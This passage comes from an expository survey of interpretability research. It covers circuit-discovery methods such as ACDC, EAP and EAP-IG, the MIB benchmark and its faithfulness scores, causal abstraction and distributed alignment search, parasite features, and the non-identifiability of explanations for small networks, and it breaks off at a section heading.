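1. Choose a set of prompts, a corrupted version of each, and a threshold $\tau$. Start with the full graph.
2. Go through the components from the output back to the input, and take the incoming edges of each one in turn.
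3. Replace what passes along the edge with its value from the corrupted prompt. Measure the KL divergence between the full model's predictions and those of the reduced graph. This is a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, and it is 0 when they are the same.
4. If the divergence rises by less than $\tau$, leave the edge out for good. Otherwise put it back.

With $\tau = 0.01$, for example, ACDC drops an edge whose removal raises the divergence from 0.200 to 0.205 and keeps one whose removal raises it to 0.215. One test used the Greater-Than task, in which GPT-2 small had to complete "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, and earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand.

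ACDC never reconsiders an edge it has dropped. In the model with routes A and B, it would remove whichever route it tested first, because the other still works. It would then have to keep the remaining route, so the resulting circuit would be faithful but incomplete.

ACDC also has to run the model again for every edge. Edge attribution patching (EAP) avoids this by applying attribution patching to edges, with the gradient taken at the input of the receiving component. Like attribution patching, EAP can be wrong when the gradient is not constant. For example, let the output measure be $\min(a, 1)$, where the activation $a$ is 3 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Corrupting $a$ lowers the measure from 1 to 0, but the gradient at $a = 3$ is zero, so EAP estimates no effect.

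Hanna and colleagues' solution, EAP-IG, uses integrated gradients. It blends the token vectors of the two prompts in $m$ steps, runs the model on each blend and averages the gradients:

$$\text{score}(u,v) = (z'_u - z_u)^\top\, \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial L\big(z' + \tfrac{k}{m}(z - z')\big)}{\partial z_v}$$

Here $z$ and $z'$ are the token vectors of the clean and corrupted prompts, $\partial z_v$ refers to the input of component $v$, and $L$ is a loss such as the negative of the logit difference. Hanna and colleagues use five steps. In the example, suppose the blends set $a$ to 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3. The slope is 1 at 0.6 and 0 at the other points, so the average is 0.2 and the estimated change is $-3 \times 0.2 = -0.6$. The true change is −1, but the method now detects the edge. The researcher then selects a fixed number of edges with a greedy search based on the absolute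 scores, deletes components that have no remaining inputs or outputs, and tests the circuit's faithfulness.

EAP-IG's circuits were at least as faithful as EAP's on six tasks in GPT-2 small. The gap was wide for subject-verb agreement (continuing "The keys on the cabinet" with "are" and not "is"), where EAP's circuits were completely unfaithful until they had 1,000 edges. On IOI, however, both methods levelled off at a faithfulness of 0.6 when they used the logit difference, while circuits based on exact patching soon passed 0.8. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) also found EAP less reliable than EAP-IG. With 5% of the edges, EAP-IG's circuits had a median faithfulness of 0.90 on the data they came from, and all of them exceeded 0.3, while 17 of EAP's 59 values fell below 0.3.

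### The MIB benchmark

Such comparisons depend on the choice of prompts, models and scores, so Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, fixed them in a benchmark. Its circuit tasks are IOI, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and ARC, a set of school science questions. The four main models range from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 with 8 billion parameters. Each method supplies circuits of many sizes, from 0.1% of the edges upwards, and the benchmark computes two scores from the faithfulness $f(C_k)$ of the circuit with a share $k$ of the edges:

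$$\mathrm{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\, dk, \qquad \mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\, dk$$

A higher circuit performance ratio (CPR) is better and means that the circuits favour the right answer more strongly. The circuit-model distance (CMD) measures how far the circuits' behaviour is from the model's, and 0 is best. If the faithfulness $f$ is 0.5 over half the range of circuit sizes and 1.5 over the other half, the CPR is 1, the same as for a method whose circuits are all perfectly faithful, but the CMD is 0.5 instead of 0.

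These are some of the CMD scores from 2025, all with activations from a second prompt as the replacement:

| Method | IOI, GPT-2 small | IOI, Qwen-2.5 | Arithmetic, Llama-3.1 | ARC (Easy), Llama-3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | not run | not run |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| EAP-IG | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.11 |
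| Attribution patching of whole components | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.69 |

EAP-IG did best on average. Exact patching did much worse on Qwen-2.5, which is odd because EAP and EAP-IG only approximate it. Mueller and colleagues suggest that it did worse because it is so slow that they ran it on fewer examples, and because the effect of removing one edge imperfectly predicts the effect of removing many together. Nobody knows the correct circuit in real models, so they also trained a model to contain a known circuit for IOI. They scored how well each method ranked that model's edges, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. EAP-IG scored 0.71 and exact patching scored 0.28.

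Other researchers have since raised the scores. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which one team averaged the edge scores of four methods. For IOI in GPT-2 small, this gave a CPR of 2.43, compared with 1.85 for EAP-IG. Another team got strong CMD scores by discarding edges whose estimated effect changed sign between samples of the data.

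In September 2026 the leading method was Matryoshka attribution, with an average CPR of 5.6 compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. It learns a score for every component or edge by gradient descent (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026, *Matryoshka attribution*). Each training step picks a circuit size at random, largely keeps the highest-scoring parts, patches the others with activations from a second prompt, and adjusts the scores so that the model still gives its original answer.

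However, a CPR of 5.6 means that the circuits moved the logit difference, on average, 5.6 times as far from the ablated baseline as the full model does, so it is not a sign of faithfulness. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that very high values at some circuit sizes can hide poor ones at others. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) compared the circuits they released with those of its own method, JuntaLearner, on 12 combinations of model and task. Matryoshka's higher CPR came mostly from such overshoot. On CMD, the more relevant score for explaining how a model produces a behaviour, Matryoshka averaged about 0.92 and JuntaLearner 0.24.

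### How the ablation changes the score

Faithfulness also depends on how the researcher ablates the rest of the network. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices, such as whether to ablate components or edges, which replacement values to use, and at which token positions. The seven earlier studies they reviewed each combined these choices differently. When they retested the IOI circuit, some combinations gave scores above 100% and others below 0%, compared with the original 87%. The combination closest to the original hypothesis, which ablates edges at specific token positions, gave a median well above 100%.

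Even the order of averaging affects a circuit's score. Suppose the model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 1 on another, while the circuit's is 3 and 2. Both average 2.5, so the circuit recovers 100% of the model's logit difference. Calculating the percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. *Interpretability in the Wild* averaged the logit differences first, which hides how much the circuit varies between prompts. Miller and colleagues found that the percentages varied widely, reaching tens of thousands on a few prompts.

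Miller and colleagues use a tiny Transformer to explain why there is often no single correct ablation method. The model was compiled from a program, so it is known to calculate what share of the tokens so far are the letter x. One of its edges carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. Replacing the edge's value with one from another input therefore changes nothing and makes the edge look unnecessary, while replacing it with zeros destroys the positions and makes the edge look essential. ACDC had done poorly on this model because its developers searched using values from other inputs but compared the result with the correct circuit for zero ablation. When Miller and colleagues used the same ablation for both, ACDC and two other algorithms recovered the circuit perfectly.

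*CircuitKIT* (2026) gives a more recent example from GPT-2 small, in which a variant of EAP found an IOI circuit that scored a perfect 1.00 in a patching test but only 0.22 when zeros replaced everything outside the circuit. A difference in faithfulness between two models is therefore hard to interpret unless the researchers ablated both in the same way.

### Stricter tests and the case for circuits

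A good average can also hide failures on particular inputs. To find the worst cases, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, combined 1,000 clean prompts with 1,000 corrupted ones for each of three published circuits and measured the KL divergence between the circuit's output and the model's. For IOI the average was 5.15 and the maximum 14.64. Many of the worst cases involved romantic objects, such as a kiss or a necklace, and the researchers suspect that components outside the circuit become active in these contexts. A circuit for completing descriptions of Python functions sometimes predicted the parameter "file", which appeared only in the corrupted prompt. The Greater-Than circuit did better, and its top answer matched the model's even in the ten worst cases. The test was harsher than the original ones because the corrupted prompts could differ from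 the clean ones in more than the names or numbers.

In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) turned the criteria into three statistical tests. The equivalence test checks whether the circuit and the full model outperform each other about equally often. The independence test checks whether the model without the circuit still does better on the prompts where the full model does better. The minimality test checks whether each edge in the circuit matters more than edges on randomly added paths. Two circuits in compiled Transformers passed all three tests. An induction circuit in a small trained model passed the independence and minimality tests, and the Python circuit passed only the minimality test. The IOI and Greater-Than circuits failed all three, and Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the IOI circuit's edges and about 50%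 of the Greater-Than circuit's edges with little loss of faithfulness.

Some of these failures reflect the design of the tests as much as flaws in the circuits. A circuit that keeps 87% of the logit difference on every prompt would fail the equivalence test, because the full model would always score higher. If two edges can each compensate for the loss of the other, removing either one alone may have no effect, so both can look unnecessary even though the model uses them.

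Faithfulness can also mislead researchers who use it to choose between circuits. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compared pairs of equal-sized circuits found by the same method. The circuit that was worse at recovering the mechanism had the better KL divergence in 15.9% of pairs for EAP, 20.6% for ACDC and 24.4% for EAP-IG. Measuring how many components two circuits share can mislead too. Hanna and colleagues compared a circuit for naming a capital's country with one for naming the category a word belongs to. Their component overlap was 0.58, where 1 means identical. The category circuit reached a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capitals task, but the capitals circuit reached only 0.2 on the category task.

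Defenders of circuit analysis reply that an imperfect circuit can still be informative. Shi and colleagues found that the IOI and Greater-Than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model, so these circuits clearly capture something important. Mueller and colleagues see the large differences between methods on their benchmark as evidence of progress. That conclusion is fair for locating components, but a low CMD does not establish what those components do.

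Miller and colleagues address the problem of ablation by stating the research question more precisely. Zero ablation suits a researcher who wants to include the mechanism that leads the model to predict a name next, while mean ablation suits one who takes that as given and studies how the model selects the right name. On this view, the two methods can give different scores that are both correct, because they measure different things.

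Circuits can also predict new behaviour. The IOI circuit relies on detecting the repeated name, so *Interpretability in the Wild* tested passages that repeat both names. These passages inserted "Mary had a good day" between the trip to the store and John's gift. GPT-2 small preferred "John" 23% of the time, up from less than 1%. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the error rate was 0.4%, so the added length was not the cause. The researchers concede that someone could have found these examples without knowing the circuit.

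## When a network can be said to implement an algorithm

Finding a circuit tells researchers which components produce a behaviour, but not what those components compute. To test a claim about the algorithm, such as "these heads look for the repeated name", researchers need a way to compare the network's activations with the algorithm's variables. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) ask when an algorithm that people can follow accurately describes what happens inside a network.

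Under causal abstraction, a network implements an algorithm if interventions on the algorithm's variables have counterparts in the network, and matching interventions have matching effects. If a researcher changes an intermediate result in the algorithm and makes the corresponding change in the network, both must give the same answer. Giving the same answers without interventions is not enough, because many algorithms can solve the same task.

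### Matching interventions on both sides

Formally, an algorithm is a causal graph, a set of variables with a rule for computing each one from others. An intervention replaces a variable's rule with a fixed value. A network is a causal graph too, with neurons as its variables. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, start from this condition on a network $\mathcal{L}$ and an algorithm $\mathcal{H}$:

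$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{L}_i)) = \mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)})$$

Here $i$ is an intervention on the network, and $\mathrm{Run}$ gives the values of all variables after the computation finishes. The map $\omega$ translates interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm, and $\tau$ does the same for states. A researcher can intervene on the network, run it and translate the result, or translate the intervention first and then run the algorithm with it. Both routes must give the same outcome for every $i$ that $\omega$ covers.

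*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that agreement of this kind does not show where the network represents each variable. An alignment adds that information by assigning each variable its own block of neurons and a function that reads the variable's value from the block. Some neurons may belong to no block.

Geiger, Harding and Icard illustrate this with a task that compares two pairs of objects, where the answer is yes if both pairs match or neither does. The algorithm computes $B_1$, whether the first pair matches, and $B_2$, whether the second does, then checks whether $B_1 = B_2$. In a small network with hand-picked weights, two neurons compute $\max(0, x_1 - x_2)$ and $\max(0, x_2 - x_1)$ from the first pair. Both are 0 if the objects match, and exactly one is positive if they differ. The two neurons form the block for $B_1$, and the function that reads it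 checks whether their values are equal.

Trained networks rarely have a separate block of neurons for each variable. Researchers who trained a network on this task found no such blocks, but they did find the variables after rotating the activation space. The usual definition therefore allows an alignment map $\phi$, an invertible function that turns a layer's activations into an equally long list of new coordinates. The blocks then consist of these coordinates instead of neurons. To intervene, the researcher applies $\phi$, changes one block, applies $\phi^{-1}$ and lets the network continue.

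### Swapping a partial sum

Suppose a network adds three numbers, $a$, $b$ and $c$, and the proposed algorithm computes $S = a + b$ and then outputs $S + c$. An interchange intervention sets a variable to the value it has on another input. On the base input (1, 2, 3), $S$ is 3 and the answer is 6. On the source input (4, 5, 6), $S$ is 9 and the answer is 15. With $S$ from the source and $c$ from the base, the algorithm outputs 9 + 3 = 12.

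The researcher then patches the coordinates aligned with $S$ from the source run into the base run. Unlike ordinary activation patching, this comes with an exact prediction that the network will output 12. An output of 6 would suggest that the swap had no effect, and an output of 15 would suggest that the coordinates also carried the source's $c$.

Even an output of 12 would not establish that the coordinates hold $a + b$. Because each source number is 3 more than the corresponding base number, coordinates that hold $b + c$ would also give 12 (1 + 11), as would coordinates that hold $a + c$ (2 + 10). Other pairs of inputs can distinguish these possibilities. The table compares the algorithm's predictions with the outputs of a network in which the swapped coordinates hold $b + c$.

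| Base | Source | Algorithm with $S$ swapped | Network with $b + c$ swapped | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2, 3) | (4, 5, 6) | 9 + 3 = 12 | 1 + 11 = 12 | yes |
| (1, 2, 3) | (4, 5, 9) | 9 + 3 = 12 | 1 + 14 = 15 | no |
| (7, 1, 2) | (0, 3, 4) | 3 + 2 = 5 | 7 + 7 = 14 | no |
| (2, 2, 5) | (3, 1, 7) | 4 + 5 = 9 | 2 + 8 = 10 | no |

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's prediction. Here it is 25%, but it would be 100% if the coordinates held $a + b$.

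A given IIA can mean different things on different sets of pairs. In the last row, $S$ is 4 for both inputs, so the algorithm predicts that the answer will stay at 9, and a swap that did nothing would pass. If 40% of the pairs were like this, such a swap would score 40%. On a task with yes-or-no answers, guessing scores about 50%.

### Learning the alignment

Researchers seldom know in advance which coordinates to swap. Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds them by training. In the version that *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) describes, the alignment map is an orthogonal matrix $R$, which in effect rotates the activation space. The intervention rotates both activations, replaces the first $k$ of the base's $d$ coordinates with the source's, and rotates back:

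$$h' = R^{-1}\big[(R h_{\text{source}})_{1,\dots,k},\; (R h_{\text{base}})_{k+1,\dots,d}\big]$$

For each pair of inputs, the algorithm determines the answer that the network should give after the swap. Gradient descent adjusts $R$ to make that answer more probable, by minimising $-\sum \log p(y_{\text{algorithm}} \mid \text{base, swap})$, while the network's own weights stay fixed. The researcher then measures IIA on pairs not used in training.

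The addition network shows why a rotation can help. Suppose one neuron holds $3S - 4c$, another holds $4S + 3c$, and later layers compute $S + c$ from them. The neurons are at (−3, 21) on the base input and (3, 54) on the source. Swapping only $S$ should give an output of 12, but swapping the first neuron gives 5.76 and swapping the second gives 15.24, so neither neuron stands for $S$. The coordinate along the direction (3/5, 4/5), however, is $5S$, and the coordinate along the perpendicular direction is $5c$. Swapping only the first coordinate moves the neurons to (15, 45), from which the later layers compute 12.

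DAS does not always succeed, which makes its successes more informative. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) describes a search for the carry in four-digit arithmetic problems, using a version of DAS that also learns how many coordinates to swap. A successful swap should change exactly one digit of the answer. In two checkpoints of a language model, this happened for 1.6% and 12.5% of new problems. The rates were similarly low on the problems used for tuning (3.1% and 9.4%), so overfitting was not the cause of the failure. The models may still compute a carry somewhere else or in a form that a rotation cannot isolate.

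### Any network, any algorithm

Nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires the alignment map to be a rotation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if it can be any invertible function. They proved that a perfect alignment always exists under five premises:

1. The possible inputs are countable, meaning that one could number them one by one. This is true of texts, because each is a finite string of tokens.
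2. Every layer gives different inputs different activations, so the activations always determine the input. Sutter and colleagues prove that this is almost certain for Transformers with random initial weights, if one ignores rounding.
3. At every layer, each possible output has some activation vector that makes the network produce it. This can fail for models with very large vocabularies, but in practice language models seem able to produce all their tokens.
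4. The network is large enough to give each of the algorithm's variables a neuron of its own, in an order that suits the algorithm, with at least one neuron to spare in every layer.
5. The network solves the task.

Under these premises, every algorithm that solves the same task is an abstraction of the network. The theorem covers interventions whose values come from actual inputs or from earlier swaps. These are also the interventions researchers test in practice.

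The proof constructs the map $\phi$ in two steps. The first covers the activations that ordinary inputs produce. Because these are countable and the real numbers are not, $\phi$ can map each activation vector to a list of coordinates, each of which identifies the input on its own. In the addition example, the coordinate for $S$ then determines the whole input, and therefore $S$.

The second step deals with the mixtures that swaps create. Taking the $S$ coordinate from (4, 5, 6) and the others from (1, 2, 3) gives a combination that no ordinary input produces, so $\phi^{-1}$ can send it anywhere. By the third premise, some activation vector makes the network output 12, and $\phi^{-1}$ sends the mixture there. Uncountably many vectors produce that output, enough for every mixture to have its own, so the map stays invertible. The map works like a lookup table of the answers that the algorithm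 predicts and does not depend on how the network actually adds.

This is a serious problem for claims that different models share an algorithm. If two models solve a task and meet the other premises, unrestricted maps will align both with the same algorithm, even if the models work in completely different ways. Unrestricted maps will also align both models with any rival algorithm.

Another example from Geiger, Harding and Icard shows that a permissive map can mislead even in a tiny circuit. The task is again to compare two pairs, and the circuit has two intermediate variables. $D_1$ records whether the first pair matches, but the rest of the circuit doesn't use it. $D_2$ computes the final answer directly from all four objects, and the output copies it. The circuit never separately computes whether the second pair matches. However, $D_2$ is true exactly when $B_1 = B_2$, so comparing $D_1$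 with $D_2$ recovers $B_2$. A map that uses this comparison turns the circuit into the two-step algorithm, although setting $B_1$ in the algorithm then corresponds to rewriting the rules for both $D_1$ and $D_2$.

Geiger, Harding and Icard connect the theorem to an older dispute in philosophy. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that on simple definitions of computation, almost any physical system runs almost any program. David Chalmers and others replied that the system's parts must also have the same causal structure as the program. The theorem suggests that this requirement does not solve the problem unless the mapping is also restricted.

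### Perfect scores in untrained models

The theorem establishes that a map exists, but not that anyone could find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained non-linear maps from examples, using neural networks that are invertible by design. They compared these maps with rotations and with the identity map, which leaves the neurons unchanged.

The first experiments used a small three-layer network trained to compare two pairs. With rotations, IIA for the two-step algorithm fell sharply in the third layer, as in the original DAS experiments. With non-linear maps, IIA was nearly perfect in every layer, so the drop may not show where the network keeps the two comparisons. The most complex map reached an IIA of over 80% even in a network with random weights.

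They then studied indirect object identification in Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. Their algorithm has one intermediate variable, the order of the names. When John and Mary go to the store and John gives away the milk, the order is ABAB and the algorithm outputs the second name, "Mary". If Mary gives it away instead, the order is ABBA and the algorithm outputs the first name, "John". Replacing the variable's value in the ABAB prompt with its value from an ABBA prompt should therefore change the answer from "Mary" to "John".

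With a non-linear map at the middle layer, IIA was 100% in randomly initialised models of every size. These models cannot do the task, as the theorem's fifth premise requires, so the experiment goes further than the theorem. The maps could also align the algorithm with trained models of 31 and 70 million parameters, which never learn the task, though less accurately than before training. Sutter and colleagues suspect that late in training the activations of such small models become concentrated in a few directions, making the information harder to extract.

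The perfect scores probably come from computation in the map. A random network's activations still contain the whole prompt, so a sufficiently powerful map can compute the order of the names from them and, when mapping back, produce whatever activations make the network output the right name. In that case, IIA measures the network and the map together.

For the task of comparing pairs, Sutter and colleagues also tried an algorithm that copies the first object and then computes the answer in one step. The attempt failed, with IIA staying around 50% for every kind of map. They suspect that their reversible network was too small. Geiger, Harding and Icard take the failure as a sign that the maps in the theorem are hard to learn in practice. Their reading is fair for this algorithm but not for indirect object identification, where training found perfect maps.

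### Restricting maps to linear ones

One response is to allow only rotations, or only linear maps. A rotation cannot work as a lookup table, because choosing it to fit some activations largely determines what it does to the rest. In the Pythia model with 410 million parameters, linear maps approached perfect interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) only at the end of training, and their IIA rose roughly as the model's own accuracy did.

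The restriction is reasonable only if networks store the relevant variables linearly, and some do not. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe small recurrent networks, trained to repeat sequences of symbols, in which the direction of a vector encodes the symbol and its length encodes the position. They knew of no causal variable that pretrained large language models represent non-linearly. Sutter and colleagues are less confident, citing evidence that language models place the days of the week on a circle and numbers on a helix. These examples do not settle the disagreement, because a circle lies in a plane, and a rotation can still isolate the whole plane so that it can be swapped.

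Researchers who use probes have faced the same choice, and *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) proposes a rule for choosing non-linear probes. Rescaling, rotating or shifting the activations should not change the family of allowed probes, so that the family does not depend on an arbitrary choice of coordinates. The rule does not cover interventions.

Linear maps can also succeed for the wrong reasons. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested an algorithm that no competent model of English should implement. It outputs a singular verb if the subject is a man and a plural verb if the subject is a woman, even though all the subjects are singular. Under this algorithm, "The woman next to the counter are" would count as correct.

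Two numbers are enough to show how a linear map can make this algorithm appear to work. Let $g$ be −1 for a man and 1 for a woman, and let the model choose a plural verb whenever $n$ is positive. Because the subjects are singular, $n$ is −1 for both. The map

$$\phi(g, n) = (g + n,\; g)$$

is linear and invertible. It sends the man's activations (−1, −1) to (−2, −1) and the woman's (1, −1) to (0, 1). Putting the woman's first coordinate into the man's run gives (0, −1), which maps back to $g = -1$ and $n = 1$. The model now chooses a plural verb. The swap has used gender to change number, although neither influences the other in the model. A rotation has less freedom, because it has to write along the same direction that it reads. Rotating by 45 degrees and swapping the same way would move the man's activations to (0, 0), right on the border between singular and plural.

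Sutter, Yao and colleagues call such a combination a parasite feature. It joins two directions that are causally unrelated in the model, one that separates the inputs and one that changes the output. They prove that an invertible linear map can always join them if the inputs form two tight, well-separated groups along the first direction and lie far enough from the threshold along the second. Under stricter conditions, a rotation can also join them. They regard an earlier finding about swaps that activate normally dormant subspaces as a special case.

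Parasite features also appear in real models when the search uses a rotation followed by a linear map on just two coordinates. In Pythia-1b, using this map to swap the subject's gender strongly changed the verb's number, while rotations alone had weaker effects. Few researchers would believe that result, but a second case is more realistic. The MIB benchmark had proposed that Llama-3.1-8B uses a carry variable to add two-digit numbers. For example, 27 + 64 involves a carry and 18 + 11 does not, so replacing the first sum's carry with the second's should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations alone had failed to find this variable, but the slightly more flexible map succeeded.

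However, the model hardly needed the two coordinates. It normally got 99.1% of the sums right, and it still got 98.8% right after the researchers removed both. Removing random pairs of coordinates left it at about 99.1%. This is strong evidence but not proof, because other components may have compensated. The geometry is further evidence, since the direction that separated carry sums from other sums was at right angles to the direction that changed the answer. In a control test on ordinary grammatical agreement, where "keys" takes "are", the two directions could line up. The researchers could also use the carry signal to change answers by amounts other than 10. Llama may still compute a carry, perhaps in a non-linear form, but the successful swaps are not good evidence for it.

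### Treating the map's complexity as evidence

Another reply is to allow complex maps but record how complex a map has to be. In Sutter and colleagues' experiments, the required complexity fell during training. The 410-million-parameter Pythia model starts to learn indirect object identification around training step 3,000. An eight-layer map scored almost perfectly throughout training, even on random weights. A four-layer map did nearly as well apart from a dip around step 1,000. One- and two-layer maps reached a perfect score only later in training. A natural reading is that the trained model does more of the computation itself, so a simpler map is enough.

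This suggests using the untrained model as a baseline. The eight-layer map scores about the same before and after training, so its perfect score is no evidence of what the model has learned. The linear map's score improves a great deal with training, so it does provide some evidence.

There is no agreed way to trade accuracy against complexity, so it is unclear whether a two-layer map with an IIA of 100% is better evidence than a rotation with an IIA of 85%. Researchers who study probes have proposed measures such as the length of the shortest description of a probe and its results, but they did not settle the matter. Sutter and colleagues lean towards the linear account of the Pythia results but admit that they cannot formally justify this. They also note that linear maps sometimes had a higher IIA than the model's own accuracy, so even a linear map may partly learn the task. A simple map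 does not guarantee good evidence either, since the extra flexibility that produced the parasite features was only a linear map on two coordinates.

### Demanding success on new inputs

A lookup table should fail on inputs it does not contain. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on one set of names and tested it on another, interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) was low. The perfect scores came from new sentences with familiar names, so the map could have achieved them without capturing anything general about the order of names.

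Geiger, Harding and Icard base their answer to the theorem on this kind of test. They accept that a network implements an algorithm whenever some map aligns the two, because the map lets researchers control the network in the algorithm's terms. But they deny that every implementation explains the network's behaviour. Researchers observe only a small sample of what a model does and want to predict its behaviour on other inputs or after further training. A child who compares pairs of shapes and pairs of faces by working out whether each pair matches should be able to do the same with pairs of arrows once she can tell up from down. An algorithm that explains a network's behaviour should support the same kind of prediction.

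There is some evidence that alignments can do this. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite a study in which variables located with linear maps helped predict a model's performance on variants of a task, such as asking whether a price in Canadian dollars lies between two others and then asking the same about Turkish lira. The model tended to be right when it had fitted the new input into the algorithm it already used.

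This seems the most useful of the three replies, because it tests what people want from an explanation and does not assume that representations are linear. But its usefulness depends on how the new inputs differ from the old ones. The parasite features also worked on test examples held back from training. In a new sentence, the subject's gender still separates the prompts, so the map can still use gender to change the verb. Testing more sentences of the same kind would not reveal the problem, whereas removing the aligned coordinates did reveal it for the carry.

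## Whether the evidence singles out one explanation

An alignment map of unlimited complexity can match a network to any algorithm that solves the network's task. Simpler methods have a milder version of the same problem, because several circuits or algorithms can pass the same test. Statisticians treat this as a question of identifiability.

### Estimands, equivalence classes and identifiability

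An estimand is the exact quantity that would answer a question. "How popular is the mayor?" is too vague to measure, but "the share of registered voters who would vote for her tomorrow" is an estimand, which a poll can estimate. Similarly, a researcher has to turn "Does this attention head matter?" into a quantity such as the average fall in logit difference, over a stated set of prompts, when the head's output is replaced with its value on stated corrupted prompts.

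An equivalence class is a set of hypotheses that researchers cannot tell apart using the available evidence. Joshi and colleagues give the example of two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. Looking at them, weighing them and picking them up reveal no difference, so "the left one is magnetised" and "the right one is magnetised" are equivalent until someone tests the filings with a magnet. Whether hypotheses are equivalent therefore depends on what the researcher can do to the system.

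An estimand is identifiable if it has the same value under every hypothesis that fits the evidence. Suppose a rectangle has an area of 12 and a perimeter of 14. Its sides must be 3 and 4, but either could be the width. The longer side is identifiable, because it is 4 in both cases, but the width is not. Statisticians would say the sides are identifiable up to a swap. If we knew only the area, we could not identify even the longer side, since a 2 by 6 rectangle also has an area of 12.

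Autoencoders have the same problem. Let $r$ be the encoder, which turns an input $x$ into a list of coordinates, and let $q$ be the decoder, which turns the coordinates back into the input. Joshi and colleagues point out that for any invertible function $a$,

$$\|x - q(r(x))\|^2 = \|x - (q \circ a)\big((a^{-1} \circ r)(x)\big)\|^2$$

The second autoencoder is exactly as accurate as the first but has different coordinates. In the first, one coordinate might represent speech and another music, while in the second, every coordinate might mix the two. The sparsity penalty in an SAE rules out many of these alternatives but does not guarantee that only one remains.

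### Every explanation of a tiny network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked how many explanations meet the field's standards when a network is small enough to check them all. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, trained on XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. They call two explanations of the same behaviour, under the same standards, incompatible if they describe different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

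They first looked for circuits by running every possible subnetwork on the XOR data with the rest of the network deleted, and found 85 that got every answer right. They then interpreted each circuit layer by layer, looking for logic gates that matched each neuron's activations. Activations are continuous, so the researcher has to choose a threshold that divides them into 0 and 1, and the choice can change the gate. For example, a neuron whose activation is the sum of the two inputs is an OR gate with a threshold of 0.5 and an AND gate with a threshold of 1.5. Whenever several gates fitted, they followed up each one. They found an average of 535.8 interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in all, without counting those that only swap 0 and 1 or that spread one gate over several neurons.

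They then worked in the other direction, starting from an algorithm. They picked two ways of building XOR from simpler gates, tried every assignment of groups of neurons to the intermediate gates, and measured interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). They found 159 mappings that had perfect IIA and were minimal, meaning roughly that no other mapping contained them. Both algorithms had perfect mappings, so the test could not determine which one the network uses or where in the network it is computed.

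These totals overstate the disagreement somewhat. Méloux and colleagues list all 24 interpretations of one circuit in a similar network, and two of them differ only in the last gate. That gate takes input from two neurons, $p$ and $q$, and its output is "not $p$" in one interpretation and "$q$ and not $p$" in the other. They disagree only when $p$ and $q$ are both 0, which never happens on ordinary inputs. A researcher could create that combination by patching one neuron from another input, and the output might then rule out one of the interpretations. Other differences are more serious. In half of the interpretations, the circuit's first neuron is 0 only when both inputs are 1, and in the other half it is 1 only when both inputs are 0.

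Interventions ruled out most algorithms in that network but did not narrow them to one. Of 56 formulas for XOR up to a fixed depth, only four had a valid mapping.

### Larger networks and more tasks

Méloux and colleagues repeated the counts on many networks, varying the width of the two hidden layers from 2 to 5 neurons. As the layers widened, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when they started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started from algorithms. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one minimal mapping. The circuit counts are lower bounds, because the researchers counted only circuits that left out at least about 30% of the network.

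In networks with hidden layers of three neurons, however, the number of explanations fell as the number of logic gates each network was trained on rose from one to four. Adding more gates made no significant difference. A network trained on more tasks probably has fewer spare neurons for each one. Language models have vastly more components but also vastly more tasks, so these toy results do not settle whether size or the number of tasks has the stronger effect at scale.

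One larger test used a network that classifies handwritten digits as zeros or ones. It has 784 inputs and two layers of 128 neurons, followed by three layers of three neurons and one output. The researchers could list circuits only for the narrow last part, where they found 3,209. If the first part contains a valid circuit, the whole network has at least 3,209, because that circuit can be combined with each one in the last part. But the part they could count was tiny, and they chose the network's design to make counting possible.

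None of these networks is a Transformer, and all the interpretations are Boolean logic gates. Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem may not carry over to language models, but argue that anyone who expects it to disappear should show why. In their experiments, neither simplicity nor sparsity singled out one explanation. They are also reluctant to reject a completely different explanation just because it has one more node.

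### 75 circuits for two versions of nothing new

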